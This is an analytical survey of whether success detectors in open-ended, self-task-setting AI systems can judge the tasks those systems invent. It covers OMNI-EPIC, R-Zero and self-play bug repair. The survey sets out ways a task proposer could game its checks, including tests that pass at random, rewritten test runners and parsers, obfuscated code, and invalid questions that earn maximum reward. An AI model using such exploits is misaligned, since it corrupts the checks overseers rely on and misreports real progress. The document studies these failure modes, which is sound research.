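# Whether success detectors can judge the tasks that open-ended AI systems set themselves

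## How a system that sets its own tasks decides whether they were done

Open-ended AI research studies systems that keep learning without a fixed final goal. These systems keep inventing their own tasks, whereas most machine learning begins with a task that a person chose, such as labelling images or winning at Go. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) describe the aim as a stream of products that a human observer finds both novel and learnable, and argue that any superhuman intelligence would need to be open-ended in this sense.

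A system that sets its own tasks has three parts. A task proposer, usually a language model, makes up the next task, and a solver attempts it. A success detector then decides whether the solver succeeded. This step is automated because people can't practically watch thousands of attempts.

Designers steer the proposer toward new, hard tasks because the solver learns little from easy, familiar ones. But a detector that works well on familiar tasks may work badly on unfamiliar ones. If so, the system could drift toward tasks it cannot judge and record many failed attempts as successes.

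### One turn of the cycle

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a run in which the solver is a simulated R2D2 robot that can roll forward and back, turn, jump or stand still. The proposer reads a few earlier tasks from an archive, some that the robot mastered and some that it failed, and writes a new one in English. One of the first tasks was to cross a bridge with moving segments. The bridge has five coloured segments between two platforms 20 metres apart, and each segment moves up and down every two seconds, slightly out of step with its neighbour.

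A language model then turns the description into a program that defines the simulated world, a reward for getting closer to the far platform, and a rule that ends the attempt if the robot falls. Each segment is 3 metres long in the description but 3.4 metres in the code, which divides a 17-metre gap by five. The difference doesn't matter here, but the task now has an English version and a Python version, and they can differ.

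Before any training, a novelty filter uses another model call to compare the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive, and discards it if it looks redundant or dull. The bridge task passed, so the robot trained on it by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by the reward). Training on each new task starts from the policy (the learned rule for choosing actions) that the robot acquired on the most similar task it has already mastered.

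Along with the environment, the language model writes a short function that returns true if the robot completed the task and false if it didn't. For the bridge, the function checks whether the robot has reached the end platform. If it returns false, the model revises the task, perhaps by simplifying the world or changing the reward, and the robot tries again. If the robot still hasn't succeeded when the permitted revisions run out, the system records the task in its archive as a failure.

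The proposer then repeats the process with a longer archive. Once the archive listed the moving bridge and an earlier bridge with gaps as mastered, the proposer suggested a moving bridge with gaps, and the robot learned that too. Failures also affect what it proposes. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

Faldor and colleagues argue that the success check is harder to game than the reward because the robot does not learn from the check. This is true within a single task, but the result of the check also determines which achievements the proposer builds on and which policy the next attempt starts from, so a wrong result can still affect later learning.

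### Why an unbounded task set has no hand-written test

The difficulty was already plain a year earlier, in that system's predecessor. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to pick out tasks a person would find interesting, to stop learning agents from wasting time on endless trivial variations. Most of its experiments used finite task sets. One was BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 distinct tasks. Each task is a chain of at most five instructions, and the four kinds of instruction are to go to an object, pick one up, open a door, or put one object next to another. A programmer can therefore test all 1,364 tasks by writing tests for those four kinds of instruction and the order in which they happen.

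Zhang and colleagues ran their last experiment in a simulated kitchen with no task list. GPT-4 proposed new tasks as training went on, so no one could write the tests in advance. The researchers concluded that such a system needs a "universal reward function", one that "can evaluate if *any* task has been completed or not". They therefore had GPT-4 write each task and its test together. The test for "Pick up the knife" required the knife first to be visible and then to be in the agent's grip.

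The paper's printed examples show that a test can differ from the sentence describing the task. The test for "Slice the potato with the knife" checks for a visible potato, a visible knife and finally a sliced potato, but not for what did the slicing. In a comparison condition, tests were drawn at random and GPT-4 translated them into English. One of the three printed tests ends with a knife in a pot, but its English version ends with a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave. The mistake may be GPT-4's or a transcription error, but either way an agent that did exactly what the sentence said could fail the test.

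In this kitchen, the detector's verdicts also determined which tasks came next. The system trained mostly on tasks where the agent's measured success rate was changing, and it told GPT-4 which tasks the agent did well (those with a success rate above 0.6). Such rules are learnability filters, which favour tasks that the solver appears to complete sometimes but not always. The filters can use only apparent success, because the success rates come from the detector.

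According to Zhang and colleagues, the method suits any domain where a program can query the underlying state. That includes a simulated kitchen but excludes most real ones, so "universal" overstates the result. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, name two obstacles outside games and control tasks. The state of the world has to be read from camera pixels, and some goals, such as telling an entertaining story, have no agreed criterion for success. Training a detector on human labels does not remove the problem, because the resulting models are often accurate only for the tasks and conditions in their training data.

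### Four kinds of detector

The detector in both systems above is a program that a model writes for each task. It works only if the program can read the simulator's variables and the model correctly translates the task into conditions on them. In one OMNI-EPIC task where the translation falls short, a robot must clear a construction site by picking up bricks, metal scraps and planks and placing each in the right bin. The code counts a piece as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once the piece then touches the bin, so a brick shoved against the outside of the bin counts as placed. This kind of detector can't judge some tasks at all, such as stacking boxes to resemble an elephant, because no variable records the resemblance.

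A judge is a language or vision-language model that looks at an attempt and gives an opinion on whether it succeeded. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, built an early one for a text-based kitchen, where ChatGPT invented the goals, read a transcript of what the agent did, and decided which goals the agent had reached. They describe the resulting set of goals as "virtually unbounded" because it includes anything language can express, including goals that span several steps, such as bringing an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. Du and colleagues showed a vision-language model an eight-frame video clip and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the agent had placed the cactus left of the sofa. SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for video-game worlds, also relies on a model to judge its practice.

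A judge needs a record that shows the decisive moment, and one frame per second can miss it. It must also be able to work out what the right outcome would have been (judge competence). This ability matters most for a reference-free judge, which is given the task and the attempt but no correct answer. Faldor and colleagues considered vision-language judges for their robot but rejected them as not yet accurate enough.

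Majority voting needs no outside judge. The solver answers the same question many times, and the system treats the most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. This works only if a program can check whether two answers are equal, so it suits arithmetic but not the bridge. The correct answer must also be more common than any single wrong one. If five of sixteen samples agree on a wrong answer and only four give the right one, the system accepts the wrong answer and counts the four correct samples as errors.

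The remaining option is to check the solver's work against a known result, either by running its program or by comparing its answer with a stored one. The model's opinion doesn't affect the verdict, because the correct outcome comes from somewhere else. In Absolute Zero, for instance, a 2025 system whose tasks are small computer programs, it comes from running the task itself. A model-written success check is also executed, but the model decides what it checks. Execution against a known result works only for tasks whose outcome a program or a stored reference can settle, and an open-ended system that limits itself to such tasks is somewhat less open-ended.

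### Counting the errors

A detector can label a failed attempt a success (false acceptance) or a successful attempt a failure (false rejection). The counts below, for 200 attempts at one task, are invented.

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Attempt failed | 30 | 90 | 120 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of failed attempts that the detector accepts, which is 30 out of 120 here, or 25 percent. The false rejection rate is 8 out of 80, or 10 percent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) uses "false acceptance" in this sense for failed software patches that a judge accepts.

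Neither rate gives the share of recorded successes that are false, which in the table is 30 out of 102, or 29 percent. On a harder task where only 20 of 200 attempts succeed, a detector with the same error rates accepts 18 real successes and 45 failures, so 71 percent of the recorded successes are false. Harder tasks can therefore increase the share of false successes in an archive even if the detector gets no worse. If a study reports only that share, readers can't tell whether a rise comes from harder tasks or a worse detector.

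Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, so their error rates depend on the cut-off for success. AUC ("area under the curve", sometimes written AUROC) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2. The success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that no judge achieved an AUC above 0.65 at telling real from false successes on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

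All of these measures require that the attempt either succeeded or failed. People do not always agree on which, and Du and colleagues had to settle disagreements among their human raters by majority vote. An invalid task is so ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete that it has no determinate correct outcome, so a detector's verdict on it cannot be correct or incorrect.

### Who first asked whether such systems can be controlled

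Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) present *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* as the first paper, to their knowledge, to examine how open-ended search bears on AI safety problems, though they credit Clune (2019) and Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) with touching on the subject. They focus on how indirectly the designer controls the result, rather than on success detection. In ordinary machine learning, the designer specifies the desired result and optimises for it. In open-ended search, the designer has an ideal outcome in mind but can only set incentives that might lead there, and the agents that emerge may pursue something different from both. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone regulating an economy.

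People could select among the products of the search or step in when something looks dangerous, but it isn't practical for them to do this at every step. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether learned models of human preferences, which would in effect act as judges, could guide the search instead. They acknowledge that they offer few confident recommendations. Two of the group, Lehman and Clune, later co-wrote OMNI.

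By 2024 language models had made the idea practical. Hughes and colleagues say that self-improvement requires, among other things, a scalable way for a model to evaluate its own performance, and they cite growing evidence that models can give feedback in place of people. They also want the difficulty of tasks to keep adapting to the agent, so that the tasks stay challenging and learnable. But they concede that people will find it harder to give informed oversight as the system's products grow more complex, and they call it an open problem to direct an open-ended system toward any objective without ending its open-endedness. They consider oversight and direction minimum requirements for a system worth building, and they think researchers should work on safety and capability together.

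Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that guidance that suited a system early on may stop working as the agent and its environment change, and that a model that stands in for human judgements of what is interesting may itself be misaligned. They propose overseers that evolve alongside the system, and budgets that limit how much complexity or novelty may grow from one product to the next. They answer the objection that such limits would be futile or would destroy the benefits by saying that they want early analysis of the risks, not a broad restriction on development. The two papers disagree less about judging than their titles suggest, since both predict that it will get harder.

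Sheth and colleagues also write out the definition of novelty from Hughes and colleagues, under which an observer whose knowledge stops at some moment will always find some later products harder to predict. A success detector that never updates closely resembles that observer. The resemblance is only suggestive, because predicting a product is different from judging whether a task was done. A detector could establish that a robot is standing at the far end of a bridge with moving segments without having predicted such a bridge. These sources are position papers and a research agenda, and none of them measures how often a detector errs.

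### The claim in three parts

The worry that a system will set itself tasks its success detector cannot judge combines three claims. Each could be true even if the others are false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. **Task generation moves toward harder and stranger tasks.** The records of a running system can show this, if they track how difficult its tasks are and how far they lie from earlier ones. It does not follow automatically from a reward for novelty. A learnability filter drops tasks that the solver never appears to complete, so difficulty may only keep pace with the solver's ability.

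2. **Detector accuracy falls in that direction.** Testing this takes attempts with trustworthy labels, sorted by difficulty or unfamiliarity, and a comparison of error rates or AUC across the range. A task that is hard to do may be easy to mark, as the bridge is. The capability gap between solver and judge may matter too, if a stronger solver's failures look more like successes.

3. **The resulting errors alter what the system learns or proposes next.** The cleanest test runs the same system twice, once with a reliable detector and once with a flawed one, and compares the solvers and the archives that come out. Scattered errors might wash out over many attempts. Errors that favour one kind of failure would give the solver a reason to repeat it, and the proposer a false achievement to build on.

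## Formal arguments that task selection favours tasks the detector misjudges

A learnability filter uses apparent success, so a task can look moderately hard either because it is, or because it is nearly impossible and the detector accepts many of the failures. This follows from arithmetic, without measuring a running system, as do several reasons why the problem may be smaller than it sounds.

### What a learnability filter selects

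Let p be the solver's true success rate on a task. Let T be the true acceptance rate, meaning the share of successful attempts that the detector accepts, and let F be the false acceptance rate. Successful attempts add pT to the accepted share and failed attempts add (1 − p)F, so

observed success rate = pT + (1 − p)F = F + p(T − F).

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, give the same formula for the reward that a solver receives. The difference T − F determines how much of the true signal reaches the solver. When it is 1, the detector is perfect, and when it is 0, the detector's verdict is unrelated to success. The separate F term does little harm in the training they describe, because the algorithm compares attempts at the same task and a constant cancels out. F does not cancel out in a filter, because a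 filter compares different tasks against a fixed cut-off.

Suppose a filter keeps tasks with an observed rate between 0.3 and 0.8. The three tasks below are invented.

| Task | p | T | F | Observed rate | Filter | Accepted attempts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: moderately hard, well judged | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.500 | keeps | 90% |
| B: nearly impossible, badly judged | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.406 | keeps | 3% |
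| C: nearly impossible, well judged | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | drops | 16% |

Tasks B and C are equally hard. The filter keeps B only because the detector is worse at judging it. Real successes account for 0.014 of B's observed rate of 0.406, and accepted failures account for the other 0.392.

If half of the proposed tasks resemble A, a quarter resemble B and a quarter resemble C, the filter removes C and leaves two A tasks for every B task. The share of badly judged tasks in the pool rises from 25 to 33 percent. If each task gets the same number of attempts, about 65 percent of the accepted attempts in the filtered pool are real successes, compared with 90 percent for A tasks alone.

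Without the filter, 61 percent of accepted attempts across the three tasks would be real successes, so the filter's 65 percent is a slight improvement. The filter would do much better if the detector judged B as well as it judges C, because only A would then pass.

The shift could compound over several rounds. Suppose the proposer imitates the surviving tasks, so that each round starts with the last round's share of badly judged tasks, and the well-judged proposals still split two to one between A and C. The share of badly judged tasks then rises from 25 percent to 33, 43 and 53 percent after one, two and three rounds. The constant split is a strong assumption, because the proposer might learn from C's disappearance to stop proposing hopeless tasks like it. The filter would then have no well-judged tasks left to remove.

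With B's error rates, the observed rate must lie between 0.4 (for a task the solver never completes) and 0.7 (for one it always completes), so every task judged with these error rates passes the filter, whatever its difficulty. With the error rates of A and C, a task passes only if its true success rate lies between 0.25 and 0.875. These limits are less sharp when the system makes few attempts per task, but the difference remains. With ten independent attempts per task, C passes about 10 percent of the time and B about 84 percent.

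A designer who knew T and F for each task could correct the distortion by solving the formula for p, which gives (observed rate − F) / (T − F). With Task B's own rates, this returns the true value, 0.02. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives corrections of this kind for training rewards. But a newly invented task has no labelled attempts from which to estimate its T and F. If the designer instead uses rates measured on familiar tasks, say 0.9 and 0.1, the result for B is 0.38, and B still looks suitable.

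### Rewards for disagreement

Some systems directly reward the proposer for tasks of middling difficulty. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of one language model, one to propose mathematics questions and one to answer them. The solver answers each question ten times, and the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label. If s is the share of samples that give the majority answer, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|s − ½|, less a penalty for wording that resembles other questions in the batch. Before the penalty, this reward is twice min(s, 1 − s), the form that *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses in a later system. Both forms peak at s = ½.

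Agreement does not show whether the majority is right, or whether the question has an answer. The following invented cases have ten samples each.

| Question | Answers | s | min(s, 1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 correct | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hard but valid | 5 correct, 5 different errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Valid, with a tempting mistake | 5 make the same error, 2 correct, 3 different errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
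| Invalid | 5 make the same assumption, 5 make other assumptions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Far too hard | 10 different errors | 0.1 | 0.1 |

One invalid question is "What is the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20?" If half of the sampled answers are 25, which is correct only for a square, the proposer earns the maximum reward, as it would for a good hard question. The question with the tempting mistake also earns the maximum, even though the detector rejects both correct answers (T = 0) and accepts five of the eight wrong ones (F = 0.625).

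When the majority answer is wrong, many of the rewards are still right, because most wrong answers differ from the majority answer and the system correctly rejects them. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run in which only 37 percent of the majority answers were right at the start, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were. A filter on s, the share of samples that give the majority answer, weakens this protection because it removes the questions on which few samples agree. With a lower limit of 0.3, at least 30 percent of the rewards are wrong on every remaining question whose majority answer is wrong.

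Huang and colleagues justify the 50 percent target with a lower bound on how far the solver is from the best possible policy for a question. The bound is proportional to the variance of the reward, s(1 − s), so it is largest at s = 0.5. But the "best possible policy" here is the one that earns the most reward, which means always giving the majority answer. On the rectangle question, the solver can learn a great deal by this measure by learning to always answer 25.

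Huang and colleagues also defend the filter. R-Zero trains the solver only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match the majority. They argue that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or ill-posed, so the filter should remove bad questions along with hard ones. Li and colleagues, who describe the band as 0.3 to 0.8, audited R-Zero's questions and found that the filter raised the share of invalid ones. A filter can remove invalid questions and still raise their share if it removes a larger fraction of the valid ones. Suppose 60 of 100 questions are valid, and that 30 of those are too easy, 5 are too hard and 25 fall inside the band. Of the 40 invalid questions, suppose 5 get near-unanimous answers, 10 get scattered answers and 25 fall inside the band. The filter removes 15 invalid questions, but it also removes 35 valid ones, mostly because they are too easy,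 so the invalid share rises from 40 to 50 percent.

More solvers would not necessarily help. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds disagreement between several solvers to R-Zero's reward to steer the proposer toward harder questions, but solvers can also disagree because a question is ambiguous. Li and colleagues instead reward disagreement only after a separate validity check, in which the proposer loses reward if the solver labels the question flawed in more than half of its responses. Such a check removes the incentive to write invalid questions only to the extent that the solver can recognise them.

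### A judge that has to solve the task itself

So far T and F have been numbers chosen for an example. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, derive them from a model of how a reference-free judge works. Since the judge has no correct answer to compare with, they suppose that it works out an answer of its own and accepts the attempt if the two match. The model makes three assumptions:

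- The judge's own answer is correct with probability c, its competence, independently of what the solver answered.
- When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to land on any of the other k − 1 possible answers.
- The judge accepts an attempt exactly when it matches the judge's own answer.

A correct attempt then passes whenever the judge is right, so T = c. A wrong attempt passes only if the judge makes the same mistake, so F = (1 − c)/(k − 1). For a yes-or-no verdict the AUC is ½(1 + T − F), which gives

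AUC = ½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

With four answer options the values are as follows.

| Competence c | True acceptance T | False acceptance F | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (guessing) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the model, the judge's verdicts approach chance as tasks get too hard for it, which supports the worry in one respect. But the model produces nothing like Task B. If the solver is guessing among four options, the observed success rate is exactly 0.25 however competent the judge is, and the filter drops the task. With free-form answers, k is in effect unlimited, so two independent errors almost never coincide. F is then close to zero, the AUC is (1 + c)/2, and nearly all of the judge's errors are false rejections.

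This changes if the judge and solver tend to give the same wrong answers, as models trained on similar data may. Chen and colleagues replace F with a collusion rate, the probability that the judge's own answer matches a wrong attempt, and the AUC becomes ½(1 + c − collusion rate). A judge with c = 0.4 that agrees with half of the solver's wrong answers has an AUC of 0.45, worse than guessing, although its competence is well above the 0.25 floor. With this judge, a task that the solver completes 10 percent of the time has an observed rate of 0.49, close to the middle of the band.

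If the judge is as competent when the solver is wrong as when it is right, F cannot exceed 1 − c, because the judge can't share an error more often than it makes one. A judge that solves a task more than 70 percent of the time therefore keeps hopeless tasks below the 0.3 cut-off, even if all its errors match the solver's. Task B, with T = 0.7 and F = 0.4, breaks this limit, so its judge would need another fault, such as being too easily persuaded by the solver's reasoning. But a judge with c = 0.5 that shares four-fifths of its errors with the solver also has F = 0.4, which is within the limit, and gives almost the same observed rate, 0.402.

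Chen and colleagues tested the model while an optimiser rewrote an instruction document for a fixed solver, Claude Haiku. The main judge, Claude Sonnet, scored the answers without influencing which rewrites the optimiser kept. The researchers measured c separately by having each judge answer the questions itself, counting unfinished answers as wrong. They treat the formula as an upper bound on the AUC, because random noise and extra shared errors both lower it.

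| Questions | Judge | Competence | AUC ceiling | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate science, four options | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science, four options | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

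Four of the five results do not exceed the ceiling. The exception may come from how the AUC was computed, since the science figures pool different questions while the other rows compare attempts at the same question. In a pooled comparison, a judge could beat chance without reading any answers, by scoring easy questions high and hard ones low. On the factual questions, pooling raises Sonnet's AUC from 0.735 to 0.855. Alternatively, Haiku may judge answers better than it solves questions, because seeing a candidate answer helps it.

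Haiku's 0.634 on factual questions is weak evidence for the formula, because a score below the ceiling would also be consistent with many other theories. The mathematics result is more informative, because the model predicts near-chance performance there and the judge did perform near chance. Four judges from other model families showed the same broad pattern, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57 on mathematics and 0.67 to 0.80 on factual questions. Two of them exceeded the formula's ceiling on factual questions, scoring 0.75 and 0.77 against roughly 0.67, though these figures were also pooled.

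In a small pilot, Chen and colleagues then let judges decide which rewrites to keep. On factual questions, the judge with above-chance discrimination accepted no harmful rewrites but wrongly rejected 44 percent of the useful ones. This fits the prediction that false rejections dominate when answers are free-form. Judges without clear discrimination had false acceptance rates of 33 percent on factual questions and 50 percent on mathematics. Each condition had only two or three runs, so the percentages are less informative than the kinds of error.

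### Tasks that pay the proposer and teach the solver nothing

A proposer that learns from its reward can learn to produce tasks that the detector misjudges, rather than only finding them by chance. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to plant bugs in real code repositories and to repair them. As proposer, the model breaks the code and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage, and as solver it has to make the original tests pass again. The proposer's reward is −1 for a bug that fails the system's consistency checks. For a valid bug, the reward is −0.8 if all repair attempts succeed or all fail, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is now the share of attempts that succeed.

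The proposer's reward is highest for bugs that are hard but not quite impossible. It receives 0.775 if exactly one of eight attempts repairs the bug and −0.8 if none do, so it does better with bugs whose solve rate is high enough to make eight failures unlikely. Wei and colleagues put the best target at a true solve rate of around 0.2, and direct calculation for eight independent attempts gives 0.26. They conclude that a very capable proposer could reach that target without the solver learning anything useful.

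The crudest strategy is a test that passes at random with the desired probability. In the notation above, T and F both equal the target, so the observed rate is ideal regardless of the solver's ability. Requiring tests to be deterministic does not help much, because a test can compute a pseudo-random verdict from the text of the submitted code. That verdict stays the same on a rerun but varies between solutions. If the original code has to pass, the test can check for it and always pass it.

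Fixing the tests in advance prevents this. The system does restore the test files to their original versions before it marks a repair, but the proposer still writes the script that runs them and the parser that reads the results. Wei and colleagues also describe how, even with fixed tests, the proposer can put the random failure in the program itself and obfuscate the whole codebase so thoroughly that the solver can't find it. The solver's best response is then to change nothing and receive its reward at the rate the proposer chose.

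Their other scenario requires no detector error. A "tunnel-vision" proposer finds one way to raise difficulty and keeps using it. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the proposer lengthens the numbers as the solver improves. It can also chain together tasks of moderate difficulty and require the solver to complete them all. At 70 percent success per task, the solver has about a 24 percent chance of completing a chain of four. When it reaches 90 percent per task, it has about a 25 percent chance of completing a chain of thirteen. Even if every task is hard and the detector judges each one correctly, the solver learns only a narrow skill, so an accurate detector is not enough to make a task worth practising.

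Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical, and note that a proposer unaware of its own situation might never find them. One of their experiments also suggests that the incentive was weak in practice. When they ignored the solve rate and rewarded the proposer only for passing the consistency checks, the solver did almost as well. They suggest this is because the proposer can learn little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. The same noise would make an elaborate exploit hard to learn, at least over the 150 training steps they ran. They still recommend grounding proposals in large amounts of real code and stopping self-play before the proposer strays far from its original instructions.

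### An accurate detector turns the filter into a safeguard

The example with Tasks A, B and C depends on the detector being much worse at one task than at the others. If T and F were the same for every task, the observed rate would rise steadily with the true success rate, and the filter would select on difficulty alone. The detector would not have to be especially good. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, no task with a true success rate below 0.25 passes the filter, except by chance, and at least 75 percent of the accepted attempts on every task that passes are real successes.

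A learnability filter is a serious answer to the worry that harder tasks fill the archive with false successes even when the detector gets no worse, because it discards hopeless tasks before their false successes can be added. These tasks get through only if F reaches the lower cut-off, and a designer who suspects that the detector is lenient can raise the cut-off.

Formal work also suggests that moderate noise does little lasting harm to the solver. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models learning from a detector with random errors and finds that the errors mainly slow learning down as long as T − F is positive. The direction of learning reverses only when T − F is negative, and even Task B has a positive value of 0.3. But the result does not address a proposer that seeks out the tasks with the worst verdicts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) draws a similarly optimistic conclusion about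 randomly flipped test results in coding, but acknowledges that its controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots, which a selection process can find.

### Checking can be easier than solving

If a judge can check a solution without being able to produce one, it need not get worse at judging as tasks get harder to solve. For example, *RLVE* (2025), which builds automatically checkable training tasks for language models, generates a Sudoku puzzle by hiding cells in a completed grid and checks the answer against the rules of the game, so the program never has to solve the puzzle. Finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, can also require an enormous search, but checking a proposed route takes only one pass.

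Language models can also exploit this difference. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models with about a billion parameters learned to distinguish Hamiltonian cycles from other routes almost perfectly, yet could not generate a single correct cycle. A formal model that assumes a judge must solve the task itself would be badly wrong here, because it would predict that the judge is useless. Chen and colleagues accept this point and limit their model to single-answer tasks without a rubric, outside evidence or an easy local check. However, the billion-parameter models learned from labelled examples of one kind of task, and a detector facing a newly invented task has no such examples.

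Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) come closer to an open-ended system in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. They used GPT-4o to judge a solver's answers to integration problems without access to the correct answers. GPT-4o scored 42 percent on the test problems, a qualifying exam for a university integration contest, while the solver scored 50 percent. Training on GPT-4o's verdicts nevertheless raised the solver's score to 67 percent. In another run, a smaller model trained on generated integration problems with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. It improved by 8 percent before levelling off.

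Simonds and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows that a detector can misjudge answers even when they are easy to check. The solver had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a calculator could check the result. The researchers tried four prompts for the judge. Under three of them, the solver found answers that the judge wrongly accepted, and its apparent reward increasingly exceeded its real reward. Only the most explicit prompt prevented this. The judge was able to do the arithmetic, but the looser prompts did not reliably make it do so.

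Evidence from harder mathematics is ambiguous. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compares how often models write correct steps in advanced problems with how often their verdicts on those steps match human annotators' verdicts. The second rate was consistently higher, which the paper presents as grounds for some optimism. But a judge that approved every step would match the annotators at a rate equal to the share of steps that are correct. A higher rate therefore shows that a judge does better than approving everything, which is a low bar when most steps are correct.

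How much easier checking is than solving also depends on the kind of task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that if a question has a single correct answer, anyone who can solve it can check an attempt by comparing it with their own solution, while someone who can only check might have to try a vast number of candidates to find the answer. If many answers are correct, producing one may be easier than deciding whether an arbitrary attempt is barely correct or barely incorrect. Some tasks with many correct answers are still easy to check, since there are infinitely many odd numbers and anyone can recognise one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates the computational advantage of checking from factual recognition, such as picking a name from a list, and from aesthetic preference, where no objective measurement settles who is right. An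 open-ended proposer can set tasks of all three kinds, so the ease of checking Sudoku is little evidence about how easy it is to check a task such as stacking boxes to resemble an elephant.

### False rejections push generation back

Detector errors can also make a task look harder than it is. Suppose a solver completes a free-form task half of the time, and the judge has a competence of 0.4 and makes errors independently of the solver. The judge accepts an attempt only when both it and the solver get the right answer, so the observed success rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the filter drops the task. For a solver with success rate p and a judge with competence c, the observed rate is pc, which can reach 0.3 only if both p and c are at least 0.3. The filter therefore removes tasks beyond the solver's competence and, unintentionally, tasks beyond the judge's.

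When the judge starts wrongly rejecting successes on some class of task, apparent success falls and the proposer becomes less likely to propose more tasks of that kind. In OMNI-EPIC the effect would be immediate, because a failed check leads to a revised and perhaps simpler task. Some evidence suggests that false rejections increase with difficulty. In a study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a reference-free verifier rejected 49 percent of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and only 0.6 percent in the easiest.

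If the judge errs only by rejecting correct answers, the system can't progress much beyond what the judge can solve, which largely defeats the purpose of open-ended learning. The system can also waste effort on tasks that the solver has already mastered. If the solver always succeeds and the judge accepts 60 percent of the attempts, the task looks ideally difficult and stays in the pool, and every supposed failure that the solver learns from is a correct answer. Neither problem adds false successes to the archive.

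### When each conclusion follows

Selection raises the share of badly judged tasks if they pass the filter more often than well-judged tasks, and lowers it if they pass less often. In the worked example, all the badly judged proposals passed, but only two-thirds of the well-judged ones did. If every well-judged proposal had resembled Task A, all proposals would have passed and the badly judged share would have stayed at 25 percent. If the detector had instead been too strict on Task B, with T = 0.3 and F = 0.05, B's observed rate would have been 0.055 and the filter would have removed it.

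For nearly impossible tasks, then, the pessimistic conclusion holds only if the detector's false acceptance rate is close to or above the filter's lower cut-off. A judge that solves tasks internally reaches that rate only if it shares the solver's errors or has some separate weakness, such as accepting answers too readily. Majority voting reaches it when many samples make the same mistake, or when an invalid question has one tempting interpretation. A program written for the task reaches it when it tests for something easier than the task description requires, such as giving a robot credit for a brick that only touches the outside of the bin.

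The optimistic conclusion requires false acceptance to stay below the cut-off on every kind of task that the proposer can reach, so a low average isn't enough. In the worked example, the false acceptance rate averages 0.175 across all proposals, well below 0.3, yet a third of the surviving tasks are badly judged. The argument from easy checking similarly requires that the detector perform the easy check and that new tasks continue to have one.

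The size of the effect depends on the proposer. A proposer that does not learn from its results will produce misjudged tasks at some natural frequency, and the filter changes the mix of tasks only once. Gupta and Joshi call a false acceptance exploitable when the model in training can produce what triggers it often enough for the reward to reinforce doing so. For a proposer, the trigger is a kind of task, so it can learn to produce misjudged tasks more often only if they share a feature it can learn to reproduce.

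## Records of running systems: task difficulty, validity and detector accuracy

Records of running systems can show whether a proposer moves toward tasks that its detector misjudges. They are hard to interpret because, as a system invents more tasks, the tasks can become harder for the solver, more of them can be invalid, and the detector can become less accurate on the valid ones.

Invalid tasks and misjudged valid tasks are easy to confuse because both can leave a false success in the record. An invalid task, such as finding the area of a rectangle from its perimeter alone, has no definite answer for even a perfect detector to find, so the designer can only rewrite or discard it. When a question is valid but most samples make the same tempting mistake, a better detector would find the answer, so discarding the question would waste a good task.

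### The robot's tasks became harder

Faldor and colleagues ran OMNI-EPIC five times with real training, starting each run from the same three seed tasks. In the run they describe most fully, the simulated robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, according to the success checks, and the novelty filter discarded one more. Across the five runs, the share of attempted tasks that the robot learned fell as the runs went on.

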